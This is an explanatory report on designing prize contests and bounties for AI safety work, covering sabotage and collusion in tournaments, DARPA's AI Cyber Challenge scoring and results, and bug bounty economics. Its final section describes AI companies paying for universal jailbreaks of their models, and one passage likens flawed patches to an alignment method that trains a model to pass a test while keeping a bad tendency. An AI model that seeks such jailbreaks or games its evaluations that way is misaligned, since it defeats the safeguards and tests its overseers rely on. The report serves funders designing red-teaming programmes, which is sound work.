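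Strong contestants have the most to fear from sabotage. Suppose three teams have done work worth 50, 30 and 20, each team's chance of winning equals its share of the total, and the weakest team can destroy half of one rival's work. Attacking the strongest team raises the weakest team's chance of winning from 20% to 27%, while attacking the middle team raises it only to 24%. Kong-Pin Chen showed in 2003 that the most able contestants can attract so much sabotage that they no longer have the best chance of winning.

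Cutting the field to two finalists therefore encourages sabotage, because each finalist has only one rival left and the gap between prizes is usually largest in the final. With four finalists, destroying $1 of a rival's work would be worth only a third as much to the saboteur. A strong team is also a likely target in earlier rounds, because anyone who expects to reach the final would prefer not to face it there.

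### Laboratory and field evidence

A 2015 survey by Chowdhury and Gürtler reviews research on sabotage. In a laboratory experiment by Harbring and Irlenbusch, larger gaps between prizes increased both effort and sabotage. Participants sabotaged less when the instructions used the word "sabotage", which suggests that clear rules of conduct may help even before anyone enforces them.

Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm had students prepare envelopes and assess each other's output. When there was a prize for the best performance, students marked their rivals down. They also worked less, because they expected their rivals to mark them down too. A funder that asks contestants to judge each other's alignment methods could have the same problem.

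In the 1990s, football leagues began awarding three points for a win instead of two. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta found that professional teams in Spain then attacked more but also committed more fouls, and that the number of goals did not rise.

### The DARPA Shredder Challenge

In 2011 DARPA offered $50,000 to the first team to solve five puzzles made from shredded documents, with about 10,000 pieces in total. A team from the University of California, San Diego, built a website where anyone could move pieces on a shared virtual board. It promised that if it won, it would divide the prize among those who helped. About 3,500 people took part. The team started two weeks late but solved the first three puzzles in four days and rose to second place.

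Users of the open board fixed most honest mistakes quickly. On the third puzzle, they repaired 79% of wrongly broken links within two minutes and 94% within an hour. About two days into the fourth puzzle, however, members of a rival team began scattering correctly assembled pieces and piling others on top of each other. They attacked repeatedly over three days, for three minutes to an hour and a half at a time, and changed their methods as the San Diego team added defences.

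The attackers said in an anonymous email that they had recruited helpers from the message board 4chan. Members of the San Diego team later analysed the record of moves and found no conclusive evidence of a large group. A few people seem to have done most of the damage.

The team could restore the board from backups, but volunteers didn't come back, and activity fell by about 90% after the attacks. The team never solved the fourth puzzle. It finished sixth, according to UC San Diego. Money may not have been the only motive, since the email's sender also argued that crowdsourcing was a form of cheating.

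Other contests that relied on crowds had similar trouble. In DARPA's 2009 challenge to find ten balloons across the United States, the winning team had to filter out false sightings, some of which included photographs of people posing as DARPA officials. *Impossible by Conventional Means* (2020), a review of such challenges, lists misinformation or sabotage among the unexpected lessons from several.

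In *Crowdsourcing Dilemma* (2013), Naroditskiy, Jennings and colleagues argue that making attacks more expensive can backfire. In their model, two teams use open crowdsourcing, and one is slightly ahead. The weaker team can overtake the leader by attacking, unless the leader attacks too. If an attack costs 20% of the prize, the leader attacks 80% of the time and the weaker team 20%. If it costs 60%, the leader attacks 40% of the time and the weaker team 60%. The average number of attacks stays at one, but the chance that only the weaker team attacks, and therefore wins, rises from 4% to 36%.

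This result depends on the leader being able to protect itself by attacking, but the San Diego team did not try to defend its board that way. It also assumes that an attack costs less than the prize. If the funder can identify saboteurs and disqualify them, attacking is pointless. The model does support a more practical measure, limiting the damage an attack can do. In a safety evaluation contest, for example, a team that collects test questions from the public could let new volunteers propose changes but not make them directly.

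### Attacks that help the funder

Some attacks on rivals are valuable to the funder. NIST, the US standards agency, chooses encryption methods through public competitions with several rounds. Teams publish their designs, and anyone can try to break them before NIST decides which to keep. Rival teams have the skill and a strong reason to try.

In 1998, designers of the ciphers Serpent and Twofish were among the cryptographers who broke Magenta, a rival cipher from Deutsche Telekom, at the conference where the company presented it. Serpent and Twofish later became finalists. In NIST's competition for cryptography meant to resist quantum computers, Jintai Ding, a designer of the signature scheme Rainbow, helped publish an attack on a rival scheme called LUOV in 2019. NIST dropped LUOV the following year. In 2022 Ward Beullens, one of LUOV's designers, broke a version of Rainbow in a weekend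 on a laptop. Rainbow was a finalist by then, but NIST did not select it.

These attacks hurt rivals, but unlike the sabotage in the Shredder Challenge, they revealed flaws that were already there. NIST would have wanted to know about those flaws even if no rival had benefited. The Shredder Challenge attackers destroyed the San Diego team's sound work and taught DARPA nothing about the puzzles. A funder can therefore allow contestants to attack submitted entries, but not a rival's computers, staff or unfinished work. Attackers should have to publish their method so that others can check it.

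Rivals may still hold back useful attacks. Suppose ten equal teams compete for $100,000 and one of them discovers a fatal flaw in another's entry. Ignoring any change in effort, revealing the flaw at once raises the team's chance of winning from 10% to 11%, which is worth about $1,100. If the two teams later meet in the final, revealing the flaw at that point raises the chance from 50% to 100%, which is worth $50,000. The team may therefore wait, even though the flawed entry will take another team's place in the final. A separate bounty for the first team to report each flaw would encourage earlier disclosure.

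NIST's rounds took years and offered no prize money, so contestants competed mainly for reputation and influence. Reviewers could still miss serious flaws. In July 2022 NIST advanced a method called SIKE to a fourth round, and within weeks two researchers broke it in about an hour on a single processor core. Reviewers in an AI safety contest lasting a few months would probably miss more, so the organizers could keep paying for attacks on the winning alignment method after the final.

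### Collusion

The simplest way for finalists to collude is to agree to do less work. In the basic contest model, two equal finalists competing for a single $100,000 prize can each expect a profit of $25,000. If they secretly agree to split the prize and do almost nothing, each makes nearly $50,000. This is easier to arrange between two teams than among ten. The funder can make it less attractive by paying the full prize only if the winning entry is clearly better than the best one from the first round.

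Teams can also share findings. Suppose two red teams have each found 10 flaws, with none in common, and a team needs 15 to advance. If they exchange lists, both report 20 and advance, although the funder learns of no additional flaws. Dividing the points for each flaw among the teams that report it removes this advantage, since each team would then score only 10.

The funder may want to allow some cooperation. The simulations of the Navy's programme suggested large gains from sharing breakthroughs, and *Teamwork in Contests* (Lemus and Marshall, 2023) found that teamwork improved results on an online platform where contestants could form teams during a contest. A funder could let teams merge openly, as long as the merged team takes only one place in the next round and receives only one survivor payment.

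The reverse problem is one team that enters under several names, which helps it if judging is noisy enough. In the basic model, a team that divides its work equally between two entries multiplies its total weight in the formula by 2¹⁻ʳ, where a lower r means noisier judging. Against a single rival that does the same total work, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 59% if r = 0.5, stays at 50% if r = 1, and falls to 33% if r = 2.

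Splitting is even more tempting if the funder shares the prize equally among successful teams, as in Halac and colleagues' hidden contest. A team that submitted the same success under three names would collect three-quarters of the prize if only one other team succeeded. The funder needs to verify who is behind each entry before using equal shares or survivor payments.

In contests that pair attackers with defenders, the two sides can profit by colluding. Suppose an attacker earns $20,000 for breaking a defence and the defender loses $5,000. The defender can plant a flaw, tell the attacker where it is, and split the $15,000 net gain. If the defender would instead lose $50,000, it could pay the attacker $30,000 to keep a real flaw secret, leaving the attacker $10,000 better off and the defender $20,000 better off.

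If the attacker's reward equals the defender's loss, the two have no joint gain from either deal. This may be hard to arrange when the defender loses some of its chance of winning the final prize, because the value of that chance changes during the contest. The funder can also assign several attackers to each defence without revealing who they are. A defender that wants to hide a flaw then has to find and pay everyone who might report it.

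## What DARPA's staged challenges show

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, is the closest real case to the contests described so far. Teams built systems that use AI to find and repair security flaws in software without human help. Finding a flaw resembles finding an attack on an AI model, because the organisers can check either by running it. Repairing a flaw is a little like devising an alignment method, because both can pass every test and still be wrong.

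### Where the money went

DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) provided for up to $29.5 million in prizes. The organisers cut the field from 42 teams to seven after a semifinal in August 2024, and the finalists then had a year to improve their systems.

| Date | Who received money | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Seven small firms, for written proposals | $1 million each | 24% |
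| August 2024 | Seven semifinal survivors | $2 million each | 47% |
| August 2025 | Top three in the final | $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million | 29% |

Almost half the money went to teams for reaching the final. Each finalist received $2 million for advancing, while the final prizes averaged $1.2 million per finalist. In most of the models above, such large payments for advancing would weaken effort in the final. Here they also served as working capital. Trail of Bits (2025), the New York security company that finished second, described the $2 million as money for a year of refining its system. At $200,000 per person, it would pay ten engineers for that year.

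In Rosen's model, the prize should increase most between second place and first. DARPA made that step smaller than the two below it. Moving from fourth place to third, or from third to second, was worth $1.5 million, but moving from second to first was worth only $1 million. The winner's extra publicity may have made up the difference.

To collect the $2 million, a team had to outperform existing public tools and agree to publish its semifinal and final systems as open-source software. All seven finalists did so, which gave DARPA and the public the losing systems as well as the winning one. Teams did not have to publish software they had owned before the contest, which probably made the requirement easier for companies to accept.

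DARPA originally planned a separate qualifying round and research contracts for some small firms. In December 2023, it announced that it would merge the qualifying round with the semifinal and replace the contracts with the $1 million prizes (DARPA, 2023).

Each finalist also received $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credits for the scored round, according to *SoK*, a detailed study of the contest (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026). AI companies donated further credits for development. The rules barred companies that collaborated with DARPA on the contest from entering, so teams did not have to compete against the companies whose models they used.

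After the final, DARPA and ARPA-H, its counterpart for health research, offered another $1.4 million to encourage adoption. DARPA's director explained in the podcast episode *AIxCC* (DARPA, 2025) that each finalist could earn up to $200,000 in steps of $10,000. Sabin (2025) reported in *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* that the organisers would release the money only as teams showed that critical infrastructure organisations were using their tools. A funder of alignment methods could similarly pay when a developer adopts a method, since usefulness outside the contest is hard to score in advance.

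### How the final's scoring worked

In each challenge, the systems received the source code of a real program, usually with flaws the organisers had planted. They had 12 hours to search a whole program or six hours to examine a recent change to one. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) set the following points.

| Correct submission | Points at the start | Points at the deadline |
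|---|---|---|
| Proof: an input that triggers a flaw and crashes the program | 2 | 1 |
| Patch: a code change that removes a flaw and keeps the program working | 6 | 3 |
| Verdict on whether a flaw report from the organisers is correct | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bundle: a link between the proof, patch and report for one flaw | Up to 7 | Up to 5 |

Points for proofs, patches and verdicts fell steadily with time. The organisers multiplied them by

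0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × time allowed).

Suppose a system submits a proof and a patch halfway to the deadline and correctly links them as a bundle. It gets 1.5 points for the proof, 4.5 for the patch and 3 for the bundle, or 9 in total. The same work would earn 12 points at the start and 6 at the deadline. If the patch didn't work, the system would keep 1.5 points for the proof but lose 0.75 for the faulty bundle.

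The organisers also multiplied each challenge score by an accuracy factor,

1 − (1 − a)⁴,

where a is the share of submissions that were correct. A system that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, one that was right half the time lost 6% of its points, and one that was right a quarter of the time lost 32%.

This rule allowed some guessing. Suppose a system has made nine correct submissions worth 30 points in total. Three wrong patches would lower its score by only 0.1 points, nine by 1.9, and 27 by 9.5. Since a correct patch earned at least 3 points, the system could raise its score by guessing even if only one guess in ten succeeded, as long as it stopped before its accuracy fell too far.

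A patch counted only if it stopped the crashes from every proof of the same flaw, including proofs from rival teams. This gave teams a reason to look for proofs that would defeat their rivals' patches. Before the results came out, Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) described a system for choosing such proofs. A second proof of the same flaw carried no accuracy penalty, but it replaced the first and so earned fewer points.

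These proofs were useful to the organisers, as were the attacks on rival designs in NIST's encryption competitions. One proof could also defeat several teams' patches, so in a field of seven it was worth more than an attack on a single rival.

### Changes after the semifinal

In the semifinal, a system could submit a patch only for a flaw it had found, under the rules in DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024). Zhang and colleagues note that this disadvantaged systems that were good at repair but poor at discovery. DARPA removed the restriction for the final, but by then it had eliminated 35 teams, some of which might have done better under the new rules. A funder should therefore make sure that the first round tests the skills it wants in the final.

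The semifinal also had a variety bonus, which let a team double its score by finding and fixing every type of flaw. DARPA dropped this bonus in the final, where it could test variety directly with many more programs. The organisers made this possible by adopting the standard format of OSS-Fuzz, a testing service for open-source software, instead of preparing each program from scratch. The number of challenges rose from five to 53, of which 48 counted towards the score.

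With only seven teams left, the organisers could give the remaining teams more money and relax the technical restrictions. Semifinal systems ran in a closed environment and could not use specially trained language models. Finalists ran their own systems in the cloud and could train models if they followed disclosure rules.

The organisers held three unscored rehearsal rounds in April, May and June 2025, before the scored round began on 26 June. The first had two challenges and a budget of $20,000 for computing and $10,000 for AI models, according to Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025). Teams could not touch their systems once a rehearsal had started, as in the scored round.

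After each rehearsal, the organisers gave every team the data from its own system. Zhang and colleagues report that both teams and organisers found problems that could have caused failures in the final. Teams had little reason to hold back, because the rehearsals carried no points and each team received only its own data. A funder that wants to test its rules and software could run similar rehearsals, even if it can afford only one scored round.

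### Reliability and the final ranking

The scored round lasted about 143 hours. The table combines the results in Zhang and colleagues with DARPA's (2024) list of small firms it had paid before the semifinal.

| Team | $1 million before the semifinal | Points | Patches judged correct | Computing and model spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | No | 392.8 | 31 of 37 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | Yes | 219.4 | 19 of 24 | $39,600 |
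| Theori | No | 210.7 | 20 of 63 | $31,800 |
| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | No | 153.7 | 14 of 60 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | Yes | 135.9 | 11 of 11 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Yes | 105.0 | 3 of 4 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | Yes | 9.6 | 1 of 3 | $7,800 |

Zhang and colleagues examined the contest data and all seven teams' code. Their group includes people who helped run the contest and members of three finalist teams, including the winner, so they know the contest well but are not neutral.

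Reliability and accuracy reportedly decided the ranking. Trail of Bits' system stopped working after the third of seven phases, and Theori's stopped after the fourth. Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw and then crashed. 42-b3yond-6ug's system earned the second-highest score for proofs, about 70 points, but only 14 points for patches because of a bug in the software that submitted them.

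Team Atlanta's system also failed on one group of challenges, but it scored in all seven phases and built most of its lead after close rivals had stopped scoring. This was partly luck, since the team found a serious fault in one line of code six hours before the submission deadline, as its leader, Taesoo Kim, said on DARPA's podcast.

Accuracy penalties decided second place. Theori lost about 16 points to them and finished 9 points behind Trail of Bits, which it would otherwise have beaten. The lower rank cost it $1.5 million. Theori had chosen to submit some patches without proofs, but most of its errors came in bursts on one or two challenges. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its system was generating patches in parallel without properly removing duplicates.

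Many of the flaws did not require advanced methods to find or repair. Fuzzing, a long-established technique, feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 planted flaws with an ordinary fuzzer, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. The team also gave two basic AI repair agents a proof of each flaw, and they correctly repaired 31 and 33 flaws.

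These tests were easier than the contest, partly because the fuzzer received only the parts of each program that contained planted flaws and had three chances to find each one. The organisers had also made some flaws easy to find in order to test repair. Even so, Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three. The teams' more advanced methods also helped, since their systems found 22 planted flaws that the fuzzer missed.

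Rewarding reliability makes sense when a funder wants a finished product, but the ranking is less useful when it wants new ideas, because one bug can hide a good method. Andrew Carney, who managed the programme, said the scoreboard reflected how teams performed in the contest but not what they were capable of. In a contest for alignment methods, the funder could let teams restart a failed system for a small penalty, or run each entry several times and use the median score.

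Together, the teams also spent only about $356,000 of the $945,000 in credits available, and five of the seven used less than a quarter of their model credits. Some credits went unspent because systems had crashed. The winner spent the most, but the team in fourth place spent almost twice as much as the team in second. More time for testing would probably have helped more than larger allowances.

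### Two sets of numbers

DARPA first announced that the organisers had planted 70 flaws, but an editor's note in its *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) corrects the number to 63. The number of these flaws that the teams found stayed at 54, so the correction raised their success rate from 77% to 86%. News reports from the day of the announcement use the 77% figure.

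The teams patched 43 flaws, which is 80% of the 54 they found and 68% of the 63 planted. The corrected announcement also incorrectly describes 68% as the share of discovered flaws that the teams patched.

The counts of real flaws, which were already in the software before the contest, also differ. DARPA announced 18 (6 in C and 12 in Java), of which the teams had patched 11. Zhang and colleagues count 25 (10 in C and 15 in Java), of which the teams had patched 12. Neither source explains the difference. DARPA published its count while it was still disclosing flaws to the software's maintainers, so later review may have added some. The two counts may also be based on different rules for deciding when two crashes came from the same flaw.

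DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives total spending as $359,000 and the cost per successful task as about $152, which implies nearly 2,400 successes. But only about 430 submissions counted as correct in the scores that Zhang and colleagues report. DARPA's count probably includes duplicates, such as Lacrosse's many proofs of one flaw. Dividing the same spending by 430 gives about $830 per correct submission. Neither figure includes the cost of building the systems, which was presumably much larger.

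### Repairs that passed the tests

The number of patched flaws depends on how well the organisers could recognise a good patch. They checked that the program still worked and that the known proofs no longer crashed it. Both checks can miss a repair that hides a fault or damages something else.

Zhang and colleagues measured this problem for the two basic repair agents. Two people reviewed every patch that had passed the automatic checks, which took two weeks of work in total. They rejected 20 of one agent's 53 patches (38%) and 26 of the other's 57 (46%). Zhang and colleagues did not give the finalists' patches the same manual review, so these rates do not apply to them.

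Some of the bad patches stopped an endless loop by arbitrarily limiting the number of repetitions, without fixing the error that caused it. Another made an image program produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. An alignment method could fail similarly, for instance by training a model to avoid the exact questions in a test while leaving the bad tendency in place.

Testing patches against rivals' proofs of vulnerability exposes a flawed patch only if some team finds a proof that defeats it. A funder should therefore set aside money for experts to review the best entries by hand.

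### Earlier challenges without survivor payments

DARPA's first Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles in March 2004, offered $1 million to the fastest team to complete a 142-mile desert course within the time limit. The best vehicle travelled less than eight miles, and DARPA awarded no prize. It repeated the race in October 2005 over 132 miles, with a prize of $2 million. Five vehicles finished, and Stanford University won.

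Teams had to pass elimination rounds before each race but won no prize money for doing so. They still made great progress in 19 months. Large payments to survivors are therefore not always necessary, at least when teams can find other support. Volkswagen, for example, backed Stanford's team and supplied its car.

The Robotics Challenge of 2012 to 2015, in which robots performed disaster-relief tasks, shows the danger of relying too much on an early round. DARPA planned to fund the eight best teams from the December 2013 trials. A team from KAIST, a South Korean university, finished outside the top eight. DARPA still allowed lower-ranked teams into the final, and KAIST won the $2 million first prize there in June 2015. If DARPA had admitted only the top eight, it would have eliminated the eventual winner.

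### Funded and self-funded teams

Several DARPA challenges had separate tracks for teams that DARPA paid in advance and teams that raised their own money. These challenges provide the closest available evidence on the effects of early payments.

| Contest | Teams that DARPA paid early | Results of teams without this money |
|---|---|---|
| Urban Challenge, 2007 | 11 teams, up to $1 million each | One of the six vehicles that finished; no prizes |
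| Cyber Grand Challenge, 2016 | Selected teams with research contracts | Shellphish came third |
| Subterranean Challenge, 2021 | Selected teams with research contracts | No prizes in the physical final, but some success in simulation |
| AI Cyber Challenge, 2025 | Seven small firms, $1 million each | First, third and fourth places |

In the Urban Challenge, driverless vehicles had to follow traffic rules on a course with other cars. Teams that DARPA had funded through contracts won all three prizes, although dozens of teams had entered without contracts. But Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, which came first and second, had also taken the top places in the 2005 race, before DARPA offered this funding. DARPA had chosen teams that were already strong, so their success is weak evidence of the funding's effect.

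In the Cyber Grand Challenge, the predecessor of the AI Cyber Challenge, competing systems found and repaired flaws in specially written programs and attacked their opponents' programs. Shellphish, a group with roots at the University of California, Santa Barbara, entered without a contract. It received $750,000 for reaching the final and another $750,000 for coming third. A two-person team from the University of Idaho also reached the final without a contract. Small teams could therefore compete without early funding, and the payment for reaching the final helped them prepare for it.

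In the Subterranean Challenge, robots searched tunnels and caves for objects. DARPA gave contracts to some teams and reserved the prizes in the physical preliminary rounds for self-funded ones. A self-funded team led by the Czech Technical University came third overall in each of the first two rounds. This let DARPA support promising newcomers after seeing their work, instead of choosing them from proposals. Funded teams still won all the prizes in the physical final. In the simulated contest, where teams didn't have to buy robots, a very small self-funded team called Coordinated Robotics won several prizes.

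Early money may therefore matter most when taking part is expensive. Many AI safety contests are more like the simulated contest, because anyone with a laptop and access to a model can look for attacks. Testing an alignment method by training a large model is more like building a robot, so small teams would need early payments more.

In the AI Cyber Challenge, government experts chose the seven small firms from written proposals, and the firms received their money about five months before the semifinal. Four of the seven reached the final, compared with three of the other 35 teams. If DARPA had picked seven of the 42 teams at random and the money had made no difference, about one of the seven would have reached the final on average, and the chance of four or more doing so would have been about 1%.

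Either the experts were good at spotting strong teams or the money helped, but the result doesn't show which. In the final, the four funded teams averaged 117 points and the other three averaged 252. This gap doesn't mean that the money did harm, because teams without it may have needed more talent or other backing to survive the semifinal. Team Atlanta, for example, included people from Samsung Research and three universities. With only seven finalists, the gap could also be due to the failures and bugs described above.

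### What the missing comparison hides

The teams found 37% of planted flaws in the semifinal and 86% in the final. Payments to the teams that advanced may have contributed to this improvement, but over the year language models also improved, the organisers relaxed the rules, and the finalists received larger computing budgets. The final also used different programs, so the same systems might have had a different success rate.

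Teams also stood to gain more than the prize money. Google later hired Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's vehicle team, and Chris Urmson, a technical leader of Carnegie Mellon's, to work on self-driving cars. Companies that sell security software can use a good result in a DARPA contest to attract customers. A less famous funder offering the same prizes might get less work from teams, especially if it couldn't publicise the winners' achievements because it had to keep dangerous attacks secret.

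DARPA's prize budget also understates what the contests cost, because it leaves out credits donated by sponsors, salaries that universities and companies paid, and the work of teams that received nothing. In the AI Cyber Challenge, about 32 of the 42 teams received neither an early award nor a survivor payment. If each of them spent $200,000, together they spent $6.4 million, more than a fifth of the prize budget. Some of that work may have been useful to them later, but much of it probably repeated what other teams were doing.

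A funder could learn more about the effect of early payments by awarding some of them by lottery. Suppose 20 small teams apply and the judges clearly prefer four. The funder could pay those four, then draw lots to choose four more from the next eight. Comparing the lottery's winners with its losers would separate the effect of the money from the judges' skill at picking teams. Eight teams are too few to detect anything but a very large effect, so funders would need to combine results from several contests.

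## Bug bounties: paying for each finding instead of for rank

Teams in the AI Cyber Challenge earned points for each flaw they found, but DARPA paid the final prizes by rank. A bug bounty programme instead pays for each valid flaw. Technology companies have bought reports of security flaws this way for many years, and some AI companies now use bounties to find ways around their models' safeguards.

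### From report to payment

The company first publishes a table of rewards and the programme's scope, meaning the products and types of flaw it will pay for. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Google, describe Google's programme in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*. Google offers the most for flaws in products where an attack could have a global impact. Its table lists maximum rewards. Reviewers may pay less for an attack that works only in limited circumstances, and may add a bonus for a good report.

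A bounty hunter who finds a flaw sends in a report. The company's engineers check whether the flaw is real, judge how serious it is, and look for earlier reports of the same problem. Most reports to Google describe nothing that a product team needs to fix. If a report is valid, the company pays the hunter, who normally gives it time to repair the flaw before publishing the details.

When several hunters report the same flaw, the company usually pays only the first. Sridhar and Ng (2021) point out in *Hacking for good* that slow repairs therefore make hunters more likely to waste their work. They studied programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for other organisations, where the median time to resolve a flaw was about 52 days. Suppose another hunter finds a particular flaw every 100 days on average. There will be about one duplicate report for every two flaws if the company takes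 52 days to fix each one, but only one for every ten if it takes 10 days.

Duplicates are harder to define for AI models. Two hunters may use very different prompts to get the same weapon instructions out of a model, and there is no faulty line of code to compare. The company could count the two attacks as one flaw if a single change to its safeguards stops both, but hunters would then have to wait for that change to learn whether they had earned a bounty.

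### A race for each flaw

In a contest for a fixed prize, every success by a rival lowers a contestant's chance of winning. A bounty hunter loses nothing when a rival finds a different flaw, but has to race anyone who is looking for the same one. Bounties expose the company to more financial risk. At $2,000 per flaw, a company that expects 40 flaws will plan to spend $80,000, but if hunters find 200, it will owe $400,000. It can cap the total, but hunters then compete for the money left in the pool even when they find different flaws.

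The duplicate rule affects both the bill and the temptation to cheat. Suppose two hunters search independently, and each finds 20 of a model's 40 flaws. On average, both find the same 10 flaws and each finds 10 that the other misses, so together they find 30. The table is based on a reward of $2,000 per flaw and an equal chance of either hunter reporting a shared find first.

| | Pay the first finder | Split the reward among finders | Pay every finder in full |
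|---|---|---|---|
| Company's bill | $60,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 |
| Bill if the hunters secretly exchange lists first | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| One hunter's earnings | $30,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| The same hunter's earnings after reporting everything under two names | $30,000 | $33,300 | $80,000 |

Paying the first finder is the hardest rule to exploit, and it encourages hunters to report quickly. It also encourages rushed reports, since a hunter who spends a day improving one could lose the whole reward. A bonus for quality can partly offset this.

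As more hunters join, each earns less from the same work. If each flaw costs $1,250 of effort to find, as in the earlier examples, each of the two hunters spends $25,000 and collects 15 rewards on average. They need a reward of at least $1,667 to break even, and at that reward the company pays $50,000 for 30 flaws. With four hunters, each collects about nine rewards, so the reward has to rise to $2,667. The company then pays $100,000 for 37 or 38 flaws, and the extra ones cost it about $6,700 each.

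### What larger rewards buy

The earliest detailed evidence comes from web browsers. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) compared three years of bounties for Google's Chrome and Mozilla's Firefox.

| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Total rewards | About $580,000 | About $570,000 |
| Number of bounties | 501 | 190 |
| Average bounty | About $1,160 | $3,000 |
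| Share of patched flaws in security advisories that came from the programme | 28% | 24% |

Mozilla paid a flat $3,000 per flaw, while Google paid between $500 and $10,000, according to Infopackets' *Google, Mozilla Save Cash with Bug Bounty Programs*. Google bought more than twice as many findings for about the same money, perhaps because the chance of a large reward attracted hunters even though they usually received a small one. The browsers also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence for a sliding scale.

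Both programmes were cheap. According to Network Computing's report on the study, Chrome's rewards averaged $485 a day, about the cost of one developer on a browser security team. That figure leaves out the time of the staff who checked the reports and the unpaid work of hunters who found nothing. Most people who earned a bounty from either programme earned only one, and few could have lived on the income.

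Sridhar and Ng analysed more than five years of HackerOne data, with over 50,000 valid reports, and estimated that a 10% higher reward brings a typical programme only 1% to 2% more valid reports (an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2). Extra reports are expensive because the company pays the higher reward for every flaw, including those that hunters would have reported anyway. Suppose a programme receives four reports a month at $1,000 each. At an elasticity of 0.2, doubling the reward brings in about 0.6 more reports a month and raises the monthly bill from $4,000 to about $9,200, so each extra report costs almost $9,000.

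However, their data did not record how serious the flaws were. Managers at HackerOne suspected that newcomers cared little about price and the best hunters cared much more. Wang and colleagues tested something close to this after Google raised its top reward from $31,337 to $101,010 in July 2024 and left rewards for the least sensitive products unchanged.

| Type of finding | Per month before | Per month after | Average reward before | Average reward after | Elasticity |
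|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 35.4 | 48.3 | $1,507 | $4,175 | 0.21 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | $2,292 | $7,558 | 0.24 |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 | 4.7 | $5,064 | $13,017 | 1.34 |

The overall elasticity is close to Sridhar and Ng's estimate, but the response was much stronger for the products where Google had raised rewards most. Reports of flaws in those products rose from about one every three months to more than three a month, an elasticity of about 7. That estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 2 to 32) because there were so few reports before the change. In two other Google programmes that kept their reward tables the same, the number of flaws rose by 11%, which could easily be chance.

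The higher rewards attracted a small group of unusually productive new hunters and drew experienced hunters towards the most valuable targets, but they did not attract more new hunters overall. Wang and colleagues suggest that people who find flaws by accident need only enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, while professionals go where the pay is best. A funder looking for rare and dangerous attacks should therefore raise its top reward and keep the others unchanged.

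### Why programmes need new hunters

In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne. They found that a hunter's chance of finding another flaw in the same programme fell faster than the rewards rose. They estimated that the expected payoff from a hunter's kth find in one programme is proportional to k^(−0.45), so the tenth is worth about a third as much as the first. Across all programmes, the payoff rises slightly with each find. Hunters therefore do better by moving to new targets.

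Programmes with twice as many hunters found slightly more than twice as many flaws, because the number of flaws found was proportional to the number of hunters to the power of 1.1. In the example above, going from two hunters to four increased the number of flaws found by only a quarter. The difference suggests that real hunters' findings overlap much less than those of identical hunters would, because real hunters bring different skills. But software with many flaws probably also attracts more hunters, so doubling the number of hunters in a particular programme would not necessarily double its findings.

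Programmes also find fewer flaws as they age. Maillart and colleagues estimate that the rate of discovery falls with time to the power of −0.4, which leaves it at about a fifth of its first-week level after a year. Sridhar and Ng similarly found that older programmes received about 2.6 fewer valid reports a month than younger ones, a large drop when the typical programme received four. They suggest adding new products to the scope. Google said on the Chromium Blog (2014) that it had raised its usual maximum reward for Chrome flaws from $5,000 to $15,000 because they had become harder to find.

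If the goal is coverage, these results favour recruiting new people over keeping a small group of proven hunters. Maillart and colleagues also recommend temporarily raising rewards after a major update, when there are new flaws to find. An AI company could do this each time it releases a model.

In 2023 Omer Akgul and colleagues surveyed 159 bug hunters, who rated rewards and the chance to learn as the most important benefits and reputation as among the least important. The worst problems were unresponsive companies and disputes over reports. A funder with a small budget may therefore gain more from fast, clear decisions than from slightly larger payments.

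### Bounties for AI safety failures

Patrick Levermore made an early case for AI safety bounties in a 2023 report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He thought they were worth trying because they could bring in more testers and produce convincing examples of AI risks. He favoured a programme in which an independent body defined dangerous abilities and paid bounty hunters who showed that a model had them. A trial might cost up to $500,000. But he worried that as models became more capable, bounties would spread so much dangerous knowledge that they did more harm than good.

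OpenAI launched a bug bounty programme that paid between $200 and $20,000 for security flaws (OpenAI, 2023), and the first 14 rewards averaged $1,287.50 (Fortune, 2023). At the time, the bounties did not cover failures of model safety. OpenAI asked people to report those through a separate form because they were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (quoted in TechRadar, *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*).

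AI companies have since started paying for some safety failures, though they run the programmes themselves and decide which findings qualify. Most of the money on offer is for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get a model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions.

| Date | Company | Who could take part | Top reward for a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic | Invited hunters | $15,000 |
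| May 2025 | Anthropic | Invited hunters and approved applicants | $25,000 |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | Invited hunters and approved applicants | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | Invited hunters and approved applicants | $25,000 |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Members of a private programme | $50,000 |

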